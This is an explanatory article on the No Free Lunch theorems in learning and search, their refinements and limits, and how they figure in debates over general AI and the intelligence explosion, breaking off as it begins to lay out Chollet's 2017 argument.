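# The No Free Lunch theorems in arguments about general AI and the intelligence explosion

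## What the No Free Lunch theorems say

The No Free Lunch (NFL) theorems are mathematical results about search and machine learning. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute published the best known of them in the 1990s, one set alone and another with William Macready. They show that all algorithms of a given kind perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Since at least 2017, some writers, including François Chollet, have used the theorems to argue that no intelligence is truly general and that machines will therefore not improve themselves explosively. Critics answer that the average is mostly over problems without patterns, unlike planning and inventing in the real world.

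Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do or learn at least as wide a range of tasks as a human can. The dispute is partly about how wide that range must be. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The classic version of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good expected human intelligence to fall far behind. Critics cite the NFL theorems as an objection to Good's starting point, a machine that is good at everything.

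### The theorem for learning

In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each an input with its correct output, and has to predict the outputs for other inputs. A spam filter, for example, learns from labelled messages. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that when errors are scored in the most common way, one can't call any learning algorithm better than another without assuming something about the rule that connects inputs to outputs.

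The simplest version needs few symbols. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, and let $f$, the target, give each input a label, 0 or 1. A learning algorithm $A$ gets a training sample $S$, which contains some of the inputs with the labels that $f$ gives them. It returns a hypothesis $h$, a guess at the label of every input in $X$. Its score is the off-training-set error, the share of wrong labels among the inputs that the sample left out:

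$$L_A(f) = \frac{1}{|X \setminus S|} \sum_{x \in X \setminus S} [\,h(x) \neq f(x)\,]$$

Here $X \setminus S$ is the set of inputs outside the sample and $|X \setminus S|$ is their number. The bracket equals 1 where the hypothesis and the target disagree, and 0 where they agree. There are $2^{|X|}$ possible targets, since each of the $|X|$ inputs can have either label. The theorem is that, for every algorithm $A$ and every choice of inputs for the sample that leaves at least one out,

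$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_{f} L_A(f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

That is the error rate of a coin toss. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the subject with this version. Wolpert's version is more general. It allows noisy labels and randomized learners, and its conclusion is that for any two algorithms, there are "as many" targets on which the first has the lower expected error as targets on which the second does. Cullen Schaffer had published a closely related result in 1994 as a conservation law for generalization performance. According to Wolpert, the name "no free lunch" came from the computer scientist David Haussler.

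Wolpert's favourite illustration of the theorem compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation is the standard way to choose among several learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, tests it on the part held back, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. No working scientist would choose this way, but the theorem covers both procedures, because each, together with its list of candidates, is itself a rule that turns a training sample into a hypothesis. Averaged over all targets, the two therefore do equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that targets on which anti-cross-validation does better are hard to construct, though the theorem guarantees that enough of them exist to make the averages equal.

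The result holds for zero-one loss, where a prediction is simply right or wrong. Wolpert points out in a Santa Fe working paper that some algorithms do better than others under quadratic loss, which squares the distance between prediction and truth. Suppose the output can be 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely. Always guessing 1 gives an average loss of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3. A learner therefore does better by guessing the middle value whatever its data, so this advantage doesn't show that learning from experience helps.

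### The theorem for search

A search algorithm has a different job. It looks for an input with a high (or low) value and can find out the value of an input only by trying it. Engineers who tune a design by running one expensive simulation after another are in this position. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the corresponding result. Let $X$ be the finite set of points to search and $Y$ the finite set of possible values, so that a problem is a function $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ and there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ problems in all. Then for any two search algorithms $a$ and $b$,

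$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of different points tried so far, and $d_m^y$ is a list of $m$ values in the order they were found. $P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)$ is the probability that algorithm $a$ has produced that list after $m$ trials on problem $f$. If the algorithm involves no randomness, this probability is either 0 or 1, and the sum counts the problems on which the algorithm produces the list. The equation then means that any given list is produced on the same number of problems, whichever algorithm is used.

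Any score $\Phi$ that depends only on the list of values, such as the highest value found so far, therefore has the same average over all $f$ for every algorithm. Wolpert and Macready noted that hill climbing, which moves from each point to its highest neighbour, is on average no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to the lowest. Neither does better on average than trying points at random.

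Both theorems assume that the sets are finite, which Wolpert and Macready regard as automatic for anything that runs on a digital computer. Both also count only new points, so returning to an old point doesn't affect a search algorithm's score, and a learner isn't scored on inputs in its training sample. The search theorem assumes that the score depends only on the values found, not on running time. The learning theorem assumes zero-one loss. Both theorems use a uniform average, giving every function from $X$ to $Y$ the same weight, however irregular the function is. Wolpert and Macready already knew that some non-uniform averages lead to the same conclusion, and later authors worked out exactly which ones do.

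### A proof with eight functions

A small example is enough to show the argument. There are eight functions that assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, called 1, 2 and 3. Three digits specify each function. For example, 011 is the function with value 0 at input 1 and value 1 at inputs 2 and 3.

The table shows two search methods that look for a 1 and may each try two inputs. The fixed method tries input 1 and then input 2. The adaptive method tries input 3 first, then input 2 if it found a 1 and input 1 otherwise. The last column shows a learner, called the repeater, that is given the values at inputs 1 and 2 and predicts that input 3 has the same value as input 2.

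| Function | Values the fixed method finds | Values the adaptive method finds | Repeater's prediction for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | right |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | wrong |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | wrong |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | right |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | right |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | wrong |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | wrong |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | right |

Each search method finds a 1 within two trials on six of the eight functions. The fixed method fails on 000 and 001, and the adaptive method fails on 000 and 010. Any other method would also succeed on six, even one designed to avoid 1s. Whichever input a method tries first, four functions have a 1 there. Of the other four, two have a 1 at whichever input it tries next. The method therefore succeeds on four functions at the first trial and on two more at the second.

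In the search columns, each of the four possible lists (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) appears exactly twice, which matches the formula. The general proof uses the same count. Each trial at a new point divides the functions that still fit the evidence into $|Y|$ groups of equal size, one for each possible value. After $m$ trials, exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions fit any given list, regardless of how the algorithm chose the points. In the example, that is $2^{3-2} = 2$. A randomised algorithm picks at random among deterministic ones, so its average is the same.

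Once the learner has seen the values at inputs 1 and 2, two functions fit the data, and they differ only at input 3, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The repeater is therefore right on four of the eight functions, and a learner that always predicts the opposite is right on the other four. With more inputs, half of the functions that fit the data have a 0 at any given unseen input and half have a 1, which gives the error of 1/2.

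The example also shows why only new points count. A search method that tries input 1 twice finds a 1 in just four functions, so it is worse than the other methods. If learners were scored on all three inputs, one that remembers the labels it has seen would have an average error of 1/6, while one that reverses them would have an average error of 5/6. The theorems compare algorithms after setting aside these differences in memory and wasted effort.

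The count comes out even because, when all functions are weighted equally, the values at different inputs are independent. Choosing one of the eight functions at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each input, and the first two tosses carry no information about the third. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin, bases his proof on this independence. He calls the result "an almost trivial theorem" and says the hard part is what to make of it. Smith (2009), in *A No Free Lunch Result for Optimization and Its Implications*, compares a function to a landscape that the searcher uncovers step by step. If every possible landscape is equally likely, a long stretch of smooth, level ground is no reason to expect more of it.

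The algorithms also have the same distribution of results, not just the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald count the errors of someone who predicts each morning, from the record of earlier mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This holds whether the rule extrapolates the past, bets against it, or ignores it and always predicts "tasty".

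### Inductive bias and prior

Suppose the repeater has seen a 0 at input 1 and a 1 at input 2. The functions 010 and 011 both fit, and the repeater chooses 011 because of its inductive bias, the assumptions by which a learner prefers some predictions over others that fit its data equally well. The contrarian has a different inductive bias, and a learner that always answers 0 has one too. A learner without any inductive bias could not choose between 010 and 011, so it would give no answer.

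This point is older than the theorems. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 1980 that learning from examples needs bias, which he defined, in the passage that Gordon and desJardins quote, as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances". He reasoned that a program which accepts every generalization consistent with its examples can never go beyond them, because for any new case some of those generalizations give one answer and some give the other. He concluded that since programs must have biases, researchers should state them openly and choose them well. Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, came close to the later theorem by proving that a priori reasoning alone cannot establish a link between fitting the training examples and predicting new ones, so anyone who trusts a method because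 it fits its training data well is making an assumption about the physical universe.

Whether a bias helps depends on which functions come up. A prior describes this by assigning each possible function a probability before any data are seen. The uniform average corresponds to a prior of 1/8 for each function in the table. A little regularity in the world is enough to make some algorithms better than others. Suppose the value changes at most once from input 1 to input 3. That rules out 010 and 101 and leaves six functions, each given a probability of 1/6. The repeater is now right in four of the six cases and the contrarian in two. Search methods also differ in how often they succeed. The fixed method, which tries two neighbouring inputs, finds a 1 in four of the six functions, while a method that tries the two ends finds one in five.

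A non-uniform prior does not settle which algorithms do better. Suppose the only possible functions are 010 and 101, each with probability 1/2. This prior is even further from uniform than the last one, and under it the contrarian is always right and the repeater always wrong. Wolpert and Macready stressed this point in reply to readers who thought that any structure in real problems would make the theorems irrelevant. Someone who wants to justify an algorithm has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. They also showed that a similar equality between algorithms holds when one averages over all possible priors instead of all possible functions.

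The relation between algorithm and world has a compact formula. Let $P(f)$ be the prior probability of problem $f$, and let $D_a(f)$ be the probability that algorithm $a$ reaches a certain score $\varphi$ on $f$ after $m$ trials. Then the probability that it reaches this score on a problem drawn from the prior is

$$P(\varphi \mid a, m) = \sum_{f} P(f)\, D_a(f)$$

Mathematicians call a sum of this form an inner product, and it is large when its two factors are large in the same places. The first factor depends only on the world and the second only on the algorithm, so an algorithm performs well when the two match. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Decades of work on it have produced algorithms that match the instances people want to solve, though nobody can write down the prior that describes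 those instances.

The meaning of "prior" is somewhat unclear here. Wolpert mostly treats $P(f)$ as a fact about the world, roughly the chance that nature produces a given problem, while many statisticians would read it as a degree of belief. The arithmetic is the same on either reading, but what could justify a particular prior depends on which reading is used.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

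Wolpert (2020) objects in particular to the misreading that the theorems recommend belief in a uniform prior. He regards the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. In arguments about AI, a more common error is to prove one claim and then use another that sounds like it.

*No algorithm is best on all problems.* Under the theorems, any two algorithms have the same total performance across all problems, so if one does better on some problem, it must do worse on another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a weaker version of the claim without averaging over problems or assuming a uniform prior. For every "data-only" learner, a fixed rule that takes in only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. They think the lesson of the NFL results is that every such rule has an inductive bias, which makes it do badly in some situations. Toussaint tells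 his students that if "general" meant making no assumptions at all, there would be no artificial general intelligence.

*No algorithm beats chance on average over all problems.* This is the theorem itself, since random search and random guessing are among the algorithms it covers. It requires a uniform average, in which every problem counts equally. It is also weaker than it may sound, because algorithms with the same average can perform very differently on individual problems. Wolpert and Macready describe the possibility that one algorithm beats another by a wide margin on a few problems and loses to it by a tiny margin on many others, in which case a cautious user might well prefer the first.

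The theorem does not imply that no algorithm is good at most of the problems people care about. If 000, 011, 100 and 111 were the only functions anyone ever needed to predict, the repeater would always be right, and the theorem would still be true because the repeater's errors would all fall on 001, 010, 101 and 110. Applying the average over all problems to the problems people care about requires a further premise, that those problems are something like a fair sample of all problems.

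That premise looks very doubtful with realistic numbers. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible black-and-white pictures of only ten by ten pixels. The number of ways to label them with two classes is $2^{2^{100}}$, which has more than $10^{29}$ digits. All the labelling tasks that people have ever set or will set are a vanishingly small share of these, so a learner that does well on them needs only a correspondingly small increase in its error rate on the rest. Suppose people cared about one labelling in a million, a far larger share than the real one, and a learner made no errors on any of these (which is possible only if its training data suffice to tell them apart). Its error rate on all the other labellings would have to rise only to 0.5000005 to restore the overall average of 1/2.

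Wolpert stated this limit from the start. In his 1996 paper, as quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he denies suggesting that algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world", and considers only what one can prove without assumptions about the targets. People still make the inference. In the lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, Grigoryan (2026) reports that pessimists about AI sometimes combine the NFL theorem with other negative results into a proof that AGI is impossible. He objects that an AGI would need to do well on the problems that agents meet in the real world, which follow a particular distribution, not the uniform one.

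The objection is sound, but the theorems do not support the optimist either. If people had needed to predict 001, 010, 101 and 110, the repeater would have failed every time. Whether one machine can be good at most of what people want done depends on how much those tasks have in common, which has to be learned by studying the tasks.

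## When the theorems hold and when they fail, 1998–2015

The theorems of the 1990s average over every function from $X$ to $Y$, but nobody faces all of those functions. Mathematicians therefore asked which smaller sets of functions also give every algorithm the same average performance. The computer scientist Joseph Culberson had already recast the original average in *On the Futility of Blind Search* (1998) as a game against an adversary who makes up values as the search proceeds.

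### Closure under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) proved in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* that when all functions in a set $F$ have equal weight, all search algorithms perform equally well on $F$ if and only if $F$ is closed under permutation. This means that reshuffling the inputs of any function in $F$ always gives a function that is also in $F$. If $f$ belongs to $F$ and $\pi$ is any permutation of $X$, then the function that gives each input $x$ the value $f(\pi(x))$ also belongs to $F$. Later authors call this result the sharpened NFL theorem. The original theorem's conditions on algorithms and scores still apply.

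Two sets of functions on three inputs show the difference. The set of functions with a single 1 (001, 010 and 100) is closed, because reshuffling the inputs only moves the 1. The set of functions whose values never fall from input 1 to input 3 (000, 001, 011 and 111) is not closed, because swapping inputs 2 and 3 turns 001 into 010, which is outside the set. The table shows how often the first trial finds a 1.

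| Input tried first | All eight functions | 001, 010, 100 | 000, 001, 011, 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

On the set with a single 1, a searcher whose first trial fails has two functions left, each with its 1 at a different untested input. Every method therefore needs two trials on average. In general, when $n$ of the $|X|$ points are good and can be anywhere, the average number of trials is $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$. On the rising set, the best method is to try input 3 first, which finds a 1 in three cases out of four. In the fourth case there is no 1 to find.

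A closed set is like a shuffled deck of cards laid face down. Knowing which cards are in the deck and crossing them off as they turn up gives the searcher no clue to where any remaining card lies. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) states that even if one knows how many untested points have each value, every arrangement of those values is still equally likely.

The rising set also shows why closure is necessary. Suppose one method tries the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3 and another in the order 1, 3, 2, and a method scores 1 if it finds the values 0, 0, 1 in that order and 0 otherwise. The first method scores 1 only on the function 001, and the second only on 010. Since the rising set contains 001 but not 010, only the first method scores a point on it. The same argument works for any set that contains a function but lacks one of its rearrangements.

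In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004), Igel and Toussaint used this construction to extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All search algorithms perform equally well if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Functions that are not rearrangements of each other can have very different probabilities. For example, 000 could have a probability of 0.4, 111 a probability of 0.3, and each of the other six functions 0.05. This prior is far from uniform, but each input still maps to 1 with probability 0.45, and no search algorithm does better than another.

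If a set of functions is closed, all search methods perform equally well on average over it, but learners may not. On the closed set 001, 010 and 100, a learner that has seen the values at inputs 1 and 2 can always work out the third, because every function has exactly one 1. The repeater, which copies the value at input 2, is right only on 100. The sharpened theorem alone therefore can't support an argument about a machine that predicts.

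### How much the rarity of closed sets proves

Few sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted them. Two functions are rearrangements of each other exactly when they take each value equally often, so the functions divide into families, and a closed set contains either all of a family or none of it. With three inputs and two values there are four families, for the functions with zero, one, two and three 1s. Choosing which families to include gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty closed sets, out of 255 non-empty sets in all. In general the number is

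$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}} - 1$$

out of $2^{(|Y|^{|X|})} - 1$. With eight inputs and two values, only 511 sets out of about $10^{77}$ are closed. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), the view that realistic problem sets are very unlikely to be closed led many researchers to conclude that NFL results hardly matter for practical search.

The count alone can't support that conclusion. It gives the chance of getting a closed set when a set of functions is drawn uniformly at random from all possible sets, and real problems don't arise that way. Critics of NFL arguments complain that a uniform average over functions has little to do with the world, and a uniform draw over sets of functions is no more realistic. Igel and Toussaint state this assumption openly and ask what would follow if the closed sets were the important ones. Some practical problems do have this form, such as guessing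 a randomly generated password, where every candidate is equally likely to work and no order of guessing is better than another.

A set may also fail to be closed without any practical consequence. Removing one non-constant function from the set of all functions on a large search space makes the algorithms' averages unequal, but the differences are far too small to notice.

Short lists of test functions, by contrast, are almost never closed under permutation, because a closed set containing a non-constant function has at least as many members as there are possible inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) compares 24 search algorithms on 16 test functions. If there are more than 16 possible inputs, the sharpened theorem doesn't rule out one algorithm winning on this list, but the win is not evidence about other functions.

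Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on the structure of practical problems. Usually some points are neighbours, such as two designs that differ in a single dimension, and the functions obey some limit that depends on which points are neighbours. If the best point is never next to the worst one, for example, some reshuffling of the inputs would bring them together, so the set of functions isn't closed under reshuffling. A cap on the number of local minima (points with lower values than all their neighbours) also prevents the set from being closed, provided some reshuffling would exceed the cap. The six functions from the previous section whose value changes at most once are a small example. They include 001 but not its rearrangement 010, and on them searching the two ends beats searching two neighbours.

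Igel and Toussaint write that breaking the condition doesn't guarantee a free lunch but makes a "free appetizer" possible. The phrase comes from Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener, who also proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem in 2002. They showed that if a search method works well on some function, it does very badly on many others that are the same almost everywhere, some of them hardly more complicated. So one method can be better than another when problems have structure, but that structure doesn't make any particular method reliable.

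### Functions with short programs

A more general kind of structure is being computable by a program of reasonable size. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, asked what a searcher would have to believe for the theorem to apply. He proved that search algorithms perform equally well exactly when, whatever the searcher has seen so far, each possible value is as likely at one untested point as at any other.

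His examples show how strange that belief would be. A genetic algorithm searches by mutating and recombining candidate solutions, which it represents as strings of genes. If the theorem applied, changing one gene of a candidate at random would alter its score by as much, on average, as replacing the whole candidate with a random one. In another example, an engineer tests a thousand designs from each of two families, and the average scores are 0.7 and 0.3. If the theorem applied, the engineer would have no reason to bet that the first family's next design will score higher than the second's, so anyone who would make that bet rejects the assumption behind the theorem.

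Streeter then considered description length. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A table listing a 4-byte score for every 500-byte candidate would take about $2^{4005}$ bits, more than any computer could store. In practice an engineer writes a program of perhaps tens of megabytes that calculates any candidate's score on demand, so the functions people actually search are extremely compressible.

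Let $F_k$ be the set of functions with a description length of at most $k$ bits, all weighted equally. Streeter proved that the algorithms don't tie on $F_k$ for a huge range of $k$. His proof uses a function $h$ that has a short program but many rearrangements, such as the remainder when the input is divided by the number of possible values. There are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ programs of $k$ bits or less, so $F_k$ has at most that many members. If $h$ has more rearrangements than this, at least one is missing from $F_k$. Since $h$ is in $F_k$, the set isn't closed under rearrangement.

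For candidates of 32 bytes and scores of one byte, the proof covers every limit on program length from the length of $h$'s own program, a few tens of bytes, up to about $9 \times 10^{77}$ bits. Streeter compares that upper bound with the number of atoms in the universe, roughly $10^{80}$. Any real computer's memory limits programs to a length far below the upper bound.

This result is stronger than the count of closed sets because it rests on a property of the functions people use. But Streeter acknowledges that he didn't show that any algorithm beats random search, or that the algorithms differ on a score anyone would care about. A function that a short program can describe also isn't necessarily easy to search. For example, the functions with a single 1 are a closed set on a search space of any size, yet describing one of them takes little more than the address of its 1. To show that a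 particular method beats random search, one has to assume something about how the values are arranged. Streeter cites Christensen and Oppacher, who did this in 2001 for a simple algorithm on functions where nearby points tend to have similar values.

### Self-play and the dispute over evolution

The search theorem assumes that the score depends only on the values found. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready dropped this assumption and found that the theorem can then fail, even with a uniform average over all problems. Their case is self-play, in which game-playing programs train against one another, as AlphaGo Zero later did in Go. After training, the designer picks a champion to face an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready score the champion by the worst result it could get against any opponent, which may occur in a game that was never played during training.

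In their smallest example, the champion has two strategies, the opponent has two replies, and each of the four pairings has a high payoff (a win) or a low one (a loss), which makes 16 possible games. A strategy is safe if it wins against both replies, and seven of the 16 games have at least one safe strategy. With two training matches, a thorough method plays strategy 1 against both replies, keeps it if it wins twice, and otherwise switches to strategy 2. It ends up with a safe strategy in all seven games. A broad method plays each strategy once, against the same reply, and keeps one that won. It ends up with a safe strategy in six. Choosing without training succeeds in four.

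Under both methods, each possible pair of training results occurs in exactly four of the 16 games, as the original theorem requires. The methods differ because two results for one strategy show whether it is safe, while one result for each strategy can show only that a losing strategy is unsafe.

The advantage persists in larger games. Let each side have $l$ strategies, let there be $l$ training matches, and let the payoffs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A champion chosen without training has an average worst-case payoff of $1/(l+1)$. Testing one strategy against every reply raises this to

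$$\frac{1}{l+1}\left[1 + \left(\frac{l}{l+1}\right)^{l+1}\right]$$

With ten strategies, the averages are about 0.091 without training, 0.100 for the broad method and 0.123 for the thorough one. As $l$ grows, the thorough method's advantage over no training approaches 37 percent. In Wolpert and Macready's own simulation of these two methods, the thorough one does at least as well as the broad one on a majority of payoff functions but not all, although they say that some self-play algorithms are superior on all problems.

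The finding matters for arguments about AI because it rules out the claim that no method can outperform another without assumptions about the problems. But it explains little about how well self-play works in practice. The payoffs in these averages are still patternless, and the worst-case payoff shrinks towards zero as the number of strategies grows, even for the better method. A program that becomes strong at a real game has to exploit regularities in that game.

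Wolpert and Macready add that the theorem still holds for typical coevolution in biology, where species adapt to one another but nobody picks a champion. This bears on an earlier dispute over *No Free Lunch* (2002), a book by William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design. Dembski argued that evolutionary search does no better than blind search when averaged over all fitness functions. He concluded that natural selection could produce complex organisms only if some intelligence had supplied a suitable fitness function. The geneticist H. Allen Orr replied in the *Boston Review* that natural selection isn't a search for a target set in advance, since all that counts is which organisms leave more descendants. Wolpert called Dembski's treatment of the theorems "written in jello", meaning that it was too vague to assess as mathematics. He also objected that species alter one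 another's fitness functions, whereas the theorems assume a fixed one, but the 2005 result greatly weakens that objection. A more basic problem is that Dembski, like later critics of general AI, took the average over all functions as a guide to what to expect in the world. On that average, as in Streeter's example, changing one gene would disrupt an organism as much as replacing its whole genome, which is not true of most real mutations.

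### Weighting problems by simplicity

Streeter's set $F_k$ gives equal weight to every function up to $k$ bits and none to the rest. An older idea is to keep every possibility and give more weight to the simpler ones. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s into a general method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. It gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs, and many researchers regard it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence.

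The method starts from a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. Imagine feeding it random bits, each from the toss of a fair coin. The chance that the bits begin with one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the computer's output starts with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. To predict the next bit, one compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$, the weights of the two possible continuations. After 0101010101, a short program that prints 01 forever contributes a large weight to continuation 0. A program that prints the same ten digits and then breaks the pattern needs extra bits to specify where the break comes, so it contributes less.

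Solomonoff proved a guarantee that has no counterpart under a uniform average. Suppose that some computable probability rule $\mu$ generates the sequence. At each step, take the squared difference between the probability that the method gives to the next bit and the true probability. The expected total of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

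so the errors must die away, and they die away sooner when the rule is simple. The method works because $M$ gives the true rule a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$ from the start, and the evidence has only that much ground to make up. If all sequences are equally likely, by contrast, every prediction is a coin toss forever. Nearly all the sequences in that average are close to random, since fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

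Streeter showed that search algorithms also no longer perform equally on average under simplicity weighting. If an objective function $h$ has a program of $k$ bits, its probability is at least $2^{-k}$. For all search algorithms to perform equally, every rearrangement of $h$'s values would need the same probability as $h$. But if $h$ has more than $2^k$ rearrangements, their probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

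In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue that a single bias towards compressible targets is enough for learning in every interesting field. Researchers often cite the NFL theorems as proof of the opposite view, that a successful algorithm needs knowledge of its particular field. Lattimore and Hutter describe a classification algorithm, modelled on Solomonoff induction, that performs well on all structured targets under what they regard as reasonable assumptions. They also prove that choosing the training examples at random helps, as practitioners had long believed.

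*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Marcus Hutter wrote with Samuel Rathmanner, goes further and calls the premise that any observation is equally possible at any point absurd for real situations. It presents Solomonoff induction as evidence that general learning is possible, since the method assumes that the environment has some structure but not which kind. The method does need little knowledge of any particular field. But a simplicity prior is still an inductive bias, and the guarantee is only as good as the match between that bias and the world. Whether one can justify the prior is a separate dispute.

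Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It might be a maze, a game or a stream of data to predict. Universal intelligence is success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

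$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of computable environments, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had proposed earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. At each step AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, using a simplicity-weighted mixture of all computable environments as its prior.

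Bruce Edmonds argued in 2006 that the NFL theorems make a universal definition of intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply to their measure, $\Upsilon$, because its sum gives the environments very unequal weights. The reply is mathematically correct, since one agent can have a higher $\Upsilon$ than another. It doesn't show that $\Upsilon$ measures what people mean by intelligence, or that anyone can build an agent with a high score.

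### What simplicity weighting leaves unsolved

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, which is its most obvious limit. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing whether any shorter program eventually prints it, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no way to tell how close the approximation is. The same difficulty affects AIXI and the measure $\Upsilon$.

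In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no computable predictor can be both very general and simple. For any computable predictor $p$, a short program can repeatedly compute $p$'s next prediction and print the opposite bit. The resulting sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than $p$, and $p$ gets every bit of it wrong. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits must itself have a complexity of roughly $n$ bits or more. Legg also showed that predictors not much larger than this minimum exist. But he proved that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, no fixed formal system can identify such a predictor and prove how powerful it is, because of the kind of incompleteness that Kurt Gödel discovered in arithmetic.

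Legg's proof doesn't average over anything, so objections to the uniform average don't apply to it. Its practical importance depends on how often a predictor encounters sequences that are too complex for it. The sequence in the proof is constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and there is no general reason to expect that sequence in the world. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a similar answer to NFL results in general. They rule out a computable intelligence that does well in every environment, but doing well in almost all or most environments would be enough. The post still takes seriously the possibility that a broader theorem might hold, and notes that people would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen complicated program. That failure may matter little under Legg and Hutter's weights, because any one complicated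 program has almost no weight.

The weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the universal computer $U$ in the formulas, because a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. Switching from one reference machine to another changes every object's description length by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that simulates one machine on the other. This is tolerable for prediction, because a badly chosen machine adds only a fixed amount to the bound on total error, and enough data will outweigh it.

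Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent that acts may have no such protection, because it learns only about the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. They constructed reference machines that give AIXI a dogmatic prior, with a high probability on an environment that never gives reward again once the agent departs from a particular policy. As long as AIXI expects some reward from that policy, it follows it, however poor it is, and so never finds out that the belief is false.

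Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has the same problem, because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter found that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on one reference machine and arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The machines in their proofs are contrived, and a more natural choice may well rank agents sensibly, but the theory contains no agreed definition of "natural". So although the NFL theorems do not apply to the formula, it does not settle which of two agents is more intelligent.

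## Chollet's 2017 case against an intelligence explosion

The best-known use of the NFL theorems against general AI is in a popular essay by François Chollet, then a Google engineer and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras. He published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" on Medium in late 2017, and later changed "impossibility" in the title to "implausibility". Chollet argued against a later version of Good's idea, in which people build a "seed AI" slightly better than themselves at solving problems, and the seed AI designs better and better AIs until they far surpass human intelligence.

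Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded to study the risks of advanced AI. He aimed only to test whether Chollet's arguments are valid, so where his replies succeed, they remove an objection to an intelligence explosion but don't show that one will happen.

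### The argument step by step

Chollet's essay is informal, but its main line of reasoning has five steps:

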